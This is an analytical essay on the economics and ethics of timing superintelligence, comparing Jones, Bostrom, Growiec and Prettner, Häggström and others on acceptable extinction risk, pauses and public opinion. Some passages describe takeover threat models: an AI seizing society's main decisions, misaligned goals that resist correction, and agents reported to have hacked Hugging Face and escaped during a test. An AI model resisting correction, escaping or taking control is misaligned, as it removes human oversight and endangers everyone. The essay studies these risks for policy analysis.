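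A society that chooses to start may later have reason to stop. As people get richer, an extra dollar does less for them, while they would lose a better life by dying. The value of a year of life, v, therefore rises, and at a risk of 1 percent society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

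Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's level. Jones sets each version so that v is 6 today:

- **γ = 1:** Utility is 6 + ln c, and v is the same. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, so consumption must grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent risk of extinction.
- **γ = 2:** Utility is 7 − 1/c, and v is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a gain of only 57 percent. That takes 4.5 years, with a risk of about 4 percent.
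- **γ = 3:** Utility is 6.5 − 1/(2c²), and v is 6.5c² − 0.5. Society should stop after 2.4 years, with consumption up by 27 percent and a risk of about 2 percent.

The AI is equally productive and equally dangerous in all three cases. The acceptable risk falls from one in three to one in fifty only because the value of extra wealth declines faster as people get richer.

Rich and poor people should therefore disagree about the gamble. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept less than 0.8 percent. Attitudes to risk also vary among people with the same income. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

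### Why a ceiling on utility matters

Utility is unbounded if γ is 1 or less, but if γ is greater than 1, no amount of consumption can raise utility above a certain ceiling. Jones tests this difference with an extreme case, a singularity that immediately gives everyone infinite consumption.

With unbounded utility, infinite consumption is infinitely valuable, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing. With γ at 2, utility is 6 today and cannot exceed 7. Even infinite consumption would add only 1 unit to the 6 that extinction would take away. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/7, about 14 percent.

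Jones's second model halves this to 7 percent. He assumes that without AI, consumption would grow by 2 percent a year and gradually bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, so he counts only the benefits the singularity would add to ordinary growth. In this model, the danger comes all at once when society adopts the AI, and later benefits count for less. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting.

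| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

A ceiling on utility does not guarantee caution. Utility is bounded whenever γ is greater than 1, which includes the first row, where γ is 1.01. Yet a 93 percent risk is acceptable there in exchange for infinite consumption, because the ceiling is 106, far above today's utility of 6. When γ is 2, the ceiling is 7, so people already have most of the utility that wealth can give them.

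Even if utility has no ceiling, a very high risk is justified only when the gains are enormous. If γ is 1 and consumption would not otherwise grow, a 90 percent risk would be worth taking only if utility rose from 6 to 60, which would require consumption to grow by a factor of e⁵⁴, or more than 10²³. For any economy that people could plausibly build, how high utility can actually get matters more than whether it has a limit in theory.

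### When AI also lengthens lives

The highest acceptable risk rises sharply if AI also halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles average life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. With γ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent.

Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units". Living longer adds years worth about as much as those extinction would take away, while getting richer makes each year only a little better, with smaller gains as wealth grows. In his model, halving the death rate raises the discounted value of a lifetime by a third, which would justify an extinction risk of about 25 percent even with no extra consumption.

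This explains most of the gap between Bostrom's high thresholds and Jones's low ones. Someone who expects superintelligence to deliver mainly more goods should accept little risk once extra wealth has lost most of its value, while someone who expects many more years of healthy life could reasonably accept much more. The choice therefore depends more on whether AI can extend life, and by how much, than on whether it can make the economy grow by 10 or 30 percent a year.

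A lower discount rate widens the difference. When Jones gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ at 2 falls from 7 to 3 percent if AI does not affect the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, it rises from 30 to 91 percent. Much of that increase comes from counting the longer lives of future generations.

In comparing longer life with extinction, Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same risk in both cases. Jones acknowledges this weakness. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives two reasons: people can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, and extinction would also destroy humanity's history, heritage and future. Giving weight to either reason would lower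 the acceptable risk.

### A stricter result

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) finds much lower thresholds for most levels of curvature. In the paper's model, an AI can do all economically valuable work and takes over the main decisions in society. If its goals match human interests, the economy grows about as fast as computing power accumulates. If they do not, everyone dies immediately. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − W₀/W₁, where W₀ is total discounted utility without the takeover and W₁ is the total if the takeover goes well.

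They also calculate how soon extinction could come and still be an acceptable risk, if it were certain to happen eventually. The figures below assume growth of 30 percent a year with the AI and 1.75 percent without it, and a discount rate of 3 percent.

| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | After 20 years |
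| 1 | 45% | After 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | After 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | After 379 years |

The paper's text mistakenly gives the threshold at a curvature of 1.5 as 0.0028 percent. The calculation yields a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28 percent.

At a curvature of 2, Jones would accept a risk of about 5 percent for growth alone, thousands of times more than Growiec and Prettner. Most of this gap comes from how close to the ceiling they place people today. Jones uses the amounts that Americans pay to avoid danger, which put people at 86 percent of the ceiling. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which puts them at more than 99.99 percent of the ceiling and leaves almost nothing to gain.

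That multiple is hard to believe. Jones notes that American living standards are only about 50 times those of the poorest countries. If people consumed 50 times the minimum, the same formula would give a threshold of about 9 percent at a curvature of 1.5 and about 1 percent at a curvature of 2. Acceptable risk still falls steeply as curvature rises, but the tiny percentages depend on the assumed consumption multiple, which is unrelated to AI.

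The results at both ends of the table are also hard to accept as guides to policy. With a curvature of 1, a society should accept certain extinction in 42 years in exchange for fast growth until then. With a curvature of 2, it should refuse a one-in-87,000 risk of extinction even if the AI would bring extraordinary wealth. Healthy young adults face about 60 times that risk of dying every year, though their deaths would not end humanity.

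Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature above 1, in line with most empirical estimates, and consider 1.5 reasonable. They acknowledge that an estimate of how people spread their spending over time may not indicate how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Such estimates also come from choices among goods people can already buy, so they provide little evidence about the value of something new, such as another century of good health.

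One of their conclusions, which depends less on curvature, is that society should be willing to pay a great deal to reduce the risk, even if utility is unbounded and the gamble is worth taking. A large benefit is a reason to accept danger, but it also makes it more valuable to improve the chance of getting that benefit.

### Comparing the thresholds with estimates of the danger

Suppose the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone is 10 percent, the figure many experts give for extinction from AI. Building it is then worthwhile under Bostrom's simple model, and under Jones's second model if γ is close to 1. If γ is 2 or 3, greater wealth alone does not justify building in Jones's model, but greater wealth and a halved death rate together do. If the risk were 40 percent, even both benefits would not be enough at those values of γ. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree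 about whether to build.

Published estimates of danger often refer to a different probability from the one in these models. "P(doom)" usually means the overall probability that AI causes human extinction, and some people include a permanent loss of human power. Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into four steps. Very capable AI arrives, it takes over, and its goals either are wrong from the start or go wrong later, in which case the AI resists correction. If each step has a 50 percent probability once it is reached, p(doom) is 0.5³ + 0.5⁴, or about 19 percent. Once the AI has taken over, however, the chance of disaster is 75 percent. The overall figure is lower because it includes futures in which the AI never arrives or never takes control.

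Someone deciding whether to allow such a takeover should compare the threshold with 75 percent, not 19 percent. An estimate of the chance of misalignment can also be too high for this purpose. Bostrom's formula uses the chance of death, which may be lower because, as he notes, misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

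## Whose interests should the calculation count?

Bostrom's 97 percent threshold counts only people who are alive today. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, while an impersonal view also counts people who might exist later. The two views can recommend opposite policies. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that a ten-year pause would cut this to 5 percent. An impersonal view strongly favours the pause, but a person-affecting view might oppose it, because the pause could lead to more deaths than it prevents among people alive today.

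### If future people count

The best-known impersonal argument is in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which estimates how many people could live if humanity settled other star systems. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each supported 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

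Bostrom put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem to make speed urgent. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the future would last a billion years at a steady level, for example, 1 percent of it is 10 million years.

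The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living and that a person's welfare counts equally no matter when that person lives or how many others exist. Bostrom thought it could still hold if later benefits were discounted somewhat. At a constant discount rate of 3 percent a year, however, cutting the risk from 10 to 9 percent would be worth a delay of only about four months.

The wait must also be fairly safe. If other dangers carried a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, ten years of waiting would cancel the gain from a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk. The wait must also end eventually. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, so a permanent halt could be almost as bad as extinction if people needed superintelligence to reach other stars. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove might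 also meet that definition. The impersonal view therefore supports a long pause much more strongly than a permanent halt.

### If only living people count

On the person-affecting view, the harm in waiting is that roughly 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose a successful superintelligence would have saved all of them. With 8 billion people alive and a 10 percent risk that superintelligence kills everyone, launching now would cause 800 million expected deaths. If a ten-year pause cut that risk to 5 percent, about 620 million people would die of ordinary causes during the pause, and the remaining risk to the survivors would add 370 million expected deaths. That total of 990 million is higher than the toll from launching now. The pause would have to cut the risk to about 2.4 percent for the two totals to be equal.

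One percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths, about as many people as now die in 16 months. On this view, reducing the risk by one point is worth a delay of 16 months, compared with 10 million years on the impersonal view. If superintelligence could prevent only half of ordinary deaths, the same reduction would justify a delay about twice as long.

Bostrom had already noticed this conflict in 2003. He wrote that someone with a person-affecting view should emphasise speed if people alive today might survive to benefit from advanced technology. If they could not, extinction would shorten each of their lives by about 40 years, so preventing it would be a very important goal but not an overriding one.

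### The dispute over Bostrom's timing paper

When Bostrom published *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in 2026, critics objected online that its moral framing decided the answer in advance. They argued that if only the welfare of living people matters, and only AI can save them from ageing, then accepting a large risk follows almost automatically. The paper states its person-affecting assumption, that only living people's welfare counts, in the abstract and again at the start of its conclusion. But it does not repeat the assumption in the sentence that calls surgery the appropriate analogy for building superintelligence, even though the comparison depends on it.

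The critics also said that living people care about more than their own welfare. If everyone became infertile but still lived long, happy lives, nobody alive would lose any years, yet most people would probably consider this a catastrophe. A calculation that included these preferences would give extinction extra weight without counting anyone unborn. If living people considered extinction ten times as bad as the deaths alone, a one-point cut in risk would be worth a delay of about 13 years instead of 16 months.

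Another objection is that some outcomes could be worse than death. Bostrom's formula allows only positive values for the quality of life, but a new world order could trap people in misery and keep them alive. Suppose they lived for 1,400 years in a condition as bad as life today is good. A 3 percent chance of that would be an expected loss equivalent to 42 good years, more than the 40 that people have left on average. The long lifespans that make success so valuable in the model would also make this failure much worse.

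Bostrom says he is leaving the impersonal perspective for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this statement "a kind of deniability clause". He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of promoting a bold claim but retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that society should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. Häggström also thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which perspective to publish first, since there may be no chance to publish the other if superintelligence goes wrong.

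Defenders of the paper answered that 8 billion living people hardly affect the total under the impersonal view, which also counts 10²³ possible people. Even a tiny cut in extinction risk could then justify letting everyone now alive die of old age. Some defenders doubt that people care much about the distant future, and point to falling birth rates. That is weak evidence, because someone can want humanity to continue without wanting more children.

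Bostrom replied that he considers the person-affecting view only one part of ethics, and that he wanted to work out what it implies, as his earlier papers had done for the impersonal view. He suggested that the person-affecting view could be one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which different ethical views have influence according to how plausible they are. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they count all possible future people equally.

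This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but anyone using the result must still decide how to combine it with other views. One method is to multiply each view's estimate of the stakes by the probability that the view is correct. The impersonal view would then usually win even at a probability of 1 percent, because its stakes are so much larger. Another method is a moral parliament, in which each view gets votes in proportion to its probability. The impersonal view would have only 1 percent of the votes, and the person-affecting majority could choose a short pause or none, perhaps with more money for medical research during any delay.

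### Conflicts among people alive today

Living people have different interests too. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, while an older person might have a 5 percent chance. The ten-year pause described above would raise the younger person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from 90 to 94 percent. It would lower the older person's chance from 90 to 57 percent, mainly because they would have a 40 percent chance of dying before the launch. Even a pause that removed all the danger from AI would leave the older person worse off.

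Bostrom expects people who are sick, poor or miserable to also have reason to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. He notes that people in poor countries have a shorter average remaining life expectancy than people in rich countries, even though many of them are young and might therefore seem to have reason to wait. His argument depends on the poor sharing in the benefits. If a small elite kept the gains, the poor would bear the risk and get very little in return, but the paper leaves aside most questions about who would benefit.

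Many ethical theories give extra weight to people who are worse off, an approach called prioritarianism. In the example, the pause would help each younger person by about 4 percentage points and hurt each older person by about 33. With equal weights, it would do more good than harm only if younger people outnumbered older people by more than about eight to one. If older people were considered worse off and their interests counted double, the ratio would have to be more than about 16 to one. Bostrom concludes that prioritarianism generally favours launching sooner.

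That conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. Older people have fewer years left, but younger people have lived fewer years so far. Bostrom also considers a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This view would favour waiting considerably longer, because young people would have more to lose and older people would gain less from superintelligence.

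Bostrom rejects the full-cup view. He thinks extra years seem unattractive in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but weaker evidence that they would accept a launch, because people so reluctant to trade away time might also be reluctant to gamble all they have left.

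People also care about one another. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this leaves out people's concern for generations not yet born, a concern he shares.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

Even a gamble that benefits people on average raises the question of who has the right to take it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping over an opening drawbridge, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas AI companies have not asked the 8 billion people they may be putting at risk. However, superintelligence could bring far greater benefits than saving five minutes.

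People differ in how much extinction risk they would accept from continued AI development. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls his limit his "Faust parameter" and sets it at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 35 releases each carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not.

Doctors normally need a patient's informed consent. Applying that rule to superintelligence would give every person on Earth a veto, and Häggström accepts that this would amount to a ban. He instead wants democratic consent from a well-informed public, and in his criticism of Bostrom he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

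A majority vote could expose a minority to a danger they had rejected, or impose a pause on sick people who would have accepted the risk. Supporters of restraint often say that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, so the duty to obtain consent falls on the developers. Their opponents answer that a government enforcing a pause also does harm, just as someone who forcibly stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient. The comparison is strongest if the treatment works and endangers only the patient, but superintelligence would also endanger people who had refused it.

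### What Americans say they want

Recent polls show that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll described in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) found almost identical majorities. Results from the Future of Life Institute (2025) and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) show that support for stronger measures depends on the alternatives.

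| Poll | Sample | Question or choice | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | How fast AI is advancing | Too quickly 63%; about the right pace 19%; too slowly 2%; not sure 16% |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | How fast AI is developing | Too fast 64%; about right 27%; too slow 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | When to develop superhuman AI | Only after scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or never, 64%; as quickly as possible 5% |
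| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe | Standards 66%; ban 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same voters | The same ban, or no regulation | Ban 63%; no regulation 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same voters | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | Agree 82%; disagree 8% |

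Support for the same temporary ban was three times as high when the alternative was no regulation as when it was mandatory standards, so a headline figure is hard to interpret without knowing the question asked. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) suggests strong support for a pause and a ban, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most Americans also do not reject AI outright. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5 percent disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

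Poll results differ on whether older or younger people are more concerned about AI, so they don't clearly show the age pattern that Bostrom's analysis might suggest. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those aged 18 to 34. The AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may not match their interests, because they may disagree about the danger, care about their families or misjudge what would benefit them.

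None of the six questions in the table is about what risk of extinction people would accept for a much longer life, which is the central trade in Bostrom's paper. Only Americans answered them, and they make up about 4 percent of the people whose consent Häggström wants.

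## If safety research is making progress, how long is it worth waiting?

A now-or-never choice leaves out the option of launching superintelligence later, after safety research has made it less dangerous. Even if launching now is better than never launching, waiting may be better still if another year of work would cut the risk sharply. How long to wait depends on how fast the risk is falling and what people lose in the meantime. The simplest models assume that everyone knows both.

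### Weighing safety progress against other dangers

Binder proposed the simplest rule in a 2021 model that Bostrom cites in his paper on timing. In this model, the only goal is human survival. Waiting exposes people to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a successful launch of superintelligence ends. Under this rule, people should wait as long as safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage each year than the other dangers lower the chance of surviving until the launch. They should launch when the two percentages are equal.

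Let h be the yearly hazard from other dangers, p the chance that a launch would end in catastrophe, and k the rate at which research lowers p. Another year of waiting adds about k × p to the chance of a successful launch and takes away about h × (1 − p). The two are equal when

p = h/(h + k).

If h is 0.1 percent and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year (a continuous rate of k = 0.105), people should launch once the risk reaches 0.9 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes 38 years to fall that far. If research makes no progress, k is zero and people should launch at any risk short of certain catastrophe, because waiting would only add danger.

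Under this rule, only human-made dangers are large enough to justify an early launch. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year. If natural disasters were the only other danger, people should wait until the launch risk fell to about 0.001 percent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that a delay would also leave humanity vulnerable to step risks, the one-time risks of introducing a technology, from other new technologies.

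The answer also depends on whose survival counts. A government that thinks it has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year would accept a risk of about 9 percent to launch. It could therefore decide to launch if research cut the risk from 12 to 5 percent, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

### Weighing safety progress against ordinary deaths

People alive today lose much more from waiting, because ordinary causes kill far more of them than global catastrophes do. Bostrom's timing model therefore replaces the hazard to humanity with each person's chance of dying. It uses the same yearly death rates as his 97 percent threshold, which are m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch.

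Waiting another year has three effects on a person's expected years of life:

- The person may die before the launch. This has a probability of m₀ and costs (1 − p)/m₁ years.
- Research lowers the launch risk by k × p, which is worth k × p/m₁ years.
- The person lives through the year itself, which is worth 1 year.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the two gains exceed the loss. Multiplying everything by m₁ and rearranging shows that people should launch once

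p ≤ (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year (k = 0.01), the threshold is 69 percent, so people should launch immediately. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year (k = 0.105), the threshold is 19 percent, which takes about 9.4 years to reach. If the risk halves every year (k = 0.69), the threshold is 3 percent, which takes about 3.9 years to reach.

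The table compares these results with Binder's rule, again with a starting risk of 50 percent and other dangers of 0.1 percent a year.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best launch for humanity's survival | Best launch for life expectancy today |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | After 170 years, at a risk of 9% | Immediately, at a risk of 50% |
| 10% | After 38 years, at a risk of 0.9% | After 9.4 years, at a risk of 19% |
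| 50% | After 8.4 years, at a risk of 0.1% | After 3.9 years, at a risk of 3% |

How long it is worth waiting depends most on which of the two aims you choose when safety research is slow. The choice matters less when research is fast, because a few years of work then remove most of the danger.

If the goal is to maximize life expectancy, the best wait is short when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. Each year of waiting loses more lives than it saves if progress is slow, while fast progress soon makes the risk so low that waiting longer gains little. With a starting risk of 50 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than about 2.3 percent a year, and the best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 8 percent a year.

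A lower starting risk makes waiting harder to justify. With a starting risk of 10 percent, a delay raises life expectancy only if the risk falls by about 20 percent a year or more. If the risk halves every year, the best wait is about 19 months.

The exact launch date matters less than whether people wait at all. In the example with 10 percent progress, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting the optimal 9.4 years raises it to about 910. Waiting 5 or 15 years gives about 875, so a society that misjudged the best date by about five years would still get most of the benefit.

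### What discounting, better lives and caution change

Bostrom then adds three complications. The table shows how long it is best to wait when the starting risk is 50 percent. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
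| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Aversion to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the extra years of life that superintelligence offers come far in the future, while the danger of the launch is immediate. With a discount rate ρ, the threshold becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + k). But if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

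Better lives after launch shorten the wait only up to a point. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, people should not launch at a risk above (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + k), where m₀ is the current death rate, ρ is the discount rate, and k is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. With a 3 percent annual discount rate and risk falling by 10 percent a year, that limit is 34 percent, so a society starting at 50 percent should still wait about 3.6 years. The limit has the same form as Binder's rule. When life after launch is good enough, only the chance of reaching it matters, and people can lose that chance by dying before launch or by launching too soon.

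Aversion to risk makes a modest difference because Bostrom assumes only a mild form of it. His power of 0.74 corresponds to a curvature of 0.26, and the studies behind it typically imply a curvature between 0.15 and 0.35. At a curvature of 1 or more, his formula would make immediate death infinitely bad, so no risk of it would be acceptable. Growiec and Prettner consider curvatures above 1, but for consumption rather than length of life. In a version of their model where extinction becomes more likely as the economy grows, a society that averse to risk would almost never choose the AI.

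All three changes matter most when safety progress is slow. When progress is 50 percent a year, the best wait stays between about three and four years regardless of these changes. The rate of progress is therefore one of the most valuable things to know, but nobody has measured it, and it may change as AI becomes more capable.

### Why Bostrom would hurry first and pause later

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once developers have built the system they intend to launch. Until then, researchers can only study weaker systems and develop methods they hope will carry over. Once they have that system, they can run it under tight restrictions, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to help with the research. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would later slow.

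He divides the time before launch into phases. Phase 1 lasts until the system is ready, and phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. In one scenario, the risk falls at these rates during the pause:

| Part of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
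| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, ending when the period of fast safety progress ends. Waiting another year would cut the risk by only about 1.3 percentage points, while about 2.5 percent of people would die of ordinary causes during that year.

Bostrom also considers speeding up phase 1. Suppose the system would take ten years to build at the default pace, with safety research lowering the risk by 5 percent a year. If people could skip those ten years and go straight to the pause, they should, even with a starting risk of 50 percent. They would launch after 1.3 years at a risk of 26 percent instead of after 11.3 years at a risk of 16 percent. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch would rise from 64 to 72 percent, because the chance of dying from ordinary causes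 during those ten years outweighs the added safety.

He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It combines acceleration now with a short pause at the end, and differs sharply from the AI Futures Project's plan, which would spread development over about a decade. The strategy depends on the person-affecting view. Under Binder's rule, avoiding ten years of other dangers at 0.1 percent a year would not come close to justifying ten percentage points of extra extinction risk.

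Many of Bostrom's recommended pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, mainly because he assumes that safety progress slows at those points. He offers these lengths as illustrations rather than forecasts. He also assumes that the starting risk is known, although in another version of his model, tests help people decide when to launch.

### What if the burst of progress does not come?

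Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, which gives Bostrom's assumption some support. But studying a more capable system does not guarantee faster progress. The system might hide its faults, or the remaining problems might take years of basic research.

Suppose a society skips the ten years because it expects the burst, but the risk keeps falling at only 5 percent a year. If it launches after 1.3 years as planned, the risk is 47 percent instead of 26 percent. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch is then about 52 percent, compared with 54 percent on the slow route. Hurrying raises that chance by 8 points if the burst comes and lowers it by 3 points if it doesn't, so hurrying is better if the chance of a burst is more than about one in four.

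A society that noticed the lack of progress could do better by extending the pause. Waiting 8.8 years would bring the chance to about 55 percent, slightly better than the slow route. Hurrying would then do no harm, because the society could wait at the end instead. This works only if it can hold back a finished system for almost nine years, despite the profit and power that launching would offer.

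For the model to hold, the system must also be harmless while people study it, which is doubtful. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, for example, escaped during a test. A system could also do harm if somebody stole it, or if its developer used it internally to build a successor. In these cases there is no clear moment of launch, and part of the danger comes before the model's decision date.

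If a finished system is dangerous to keep, safety work is better done before it exists. Suppose that keeping the system carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each year and the burst does not come. A long pause after hurrying is then no longer worthwhile, and the best choice is to launch immediately at a risk of 50 percent. On the slow route, the risk would have fallen to 30 percent by the time the system was ready. Allowing for deaths during the ten years, a person would have about a 55 percent chance of living to see a successful launch, compared with 50 percent after hurrying.

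Bostrom also considers the danger that nearly finished systems could make the whole world less safe, for instance by spreading the ability to make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled during the pause, the best pause in his scenario would shorten from 1.3 years to 6.6 months at a starting risk of 20 percent, and from 6.3 to 2.6 years at a starting risk of 80 percent. These results favour a shorter pause once the system exists, but they also weaken the case for reaching that dangerous stage sooner.

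Medical progress would lengthen the best pause. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate to 1/1,400 before the launch, the best pause at a starting risk of 50 percent would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent, it would be 14.9 years. Using existing AI to fight ageing could therefore make a long pause much easier to accept.

### Can faster progress lower the total risk?

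Bostrom favours speed because people die while they wait. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress could also make humanity more likely to survive. Their simplest model contains only state risk, so speed helps by shortening the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. If the world must pass through a stage with a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 39 percent if the stage lasts 50 years and 22 percent if it lasts 25.

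Stopping during that stage would make an eventual catastrophe certain. Going back would not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

This argument works only if technology eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think wealth could help make it safe, creating an "existential risk Kuznets curve". It is named after the pattern in which pollution rises as a country industrialises, then falls as its people become rich enough to pay for clean air. In their second model, new technology always increases the hazard, but society can reduce it by giving up some consumption. As in Jones's model, people put more weight on survival as they get richer, so they spend more on safety and the hazard eventually falls.

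Their illustration suggests that the gain from speed can be small. In it, the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Adding a little over 1 percentage point to the risk from launching superintelligence would cancel that gain.

The result also depends on good policy, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that society spends the right amount on safety as it gets richer. They cite Shulman and Thornley (2024), who argue that actual policy is far from this ideal. Shulman and Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut the 1.85 percent chance of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If governments are already missing such opportunities, greater wealth may not produce safety as quickly as the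 model assumes. The model also doesn't support leaving AI unregulated, since much of the benefit of growth comes from the stricter rules that richer people would accept.

The case for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* is weaker for step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that this part of the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, going twice as fast doubles the yearly danger but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. If ζ is 2, going twice as fast doubles the total. This could happen if advances were more dangerous when they overlapped, for example because safety teams had to divide their attention.

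Good policy can sometimes make faster progress safer even when ζ is above 1, because greater danger encourages people to spend more on safety. How well this works depends on whether one precaution can cover many advances. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against several risky experiments, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI probably needs both kinds of precaution, since a better alignment method could protect many systems but each new model would still need its own tests.

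When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed lies between standing still and going as fast as possible. Suppose that ζ is 2 and that, at today's speed, the risk over the dangerous period is 5 percent from the passage of time and 20 percent from new advances. Half speed would change these to 10 and 10 percent, lowering the total from 25 to 20 percent. A quarter of today's speed would change them to 20 and 5 percent, bringing the total back to 25 percent. If the starting figures were reversed, the safest speed would be twice today's.

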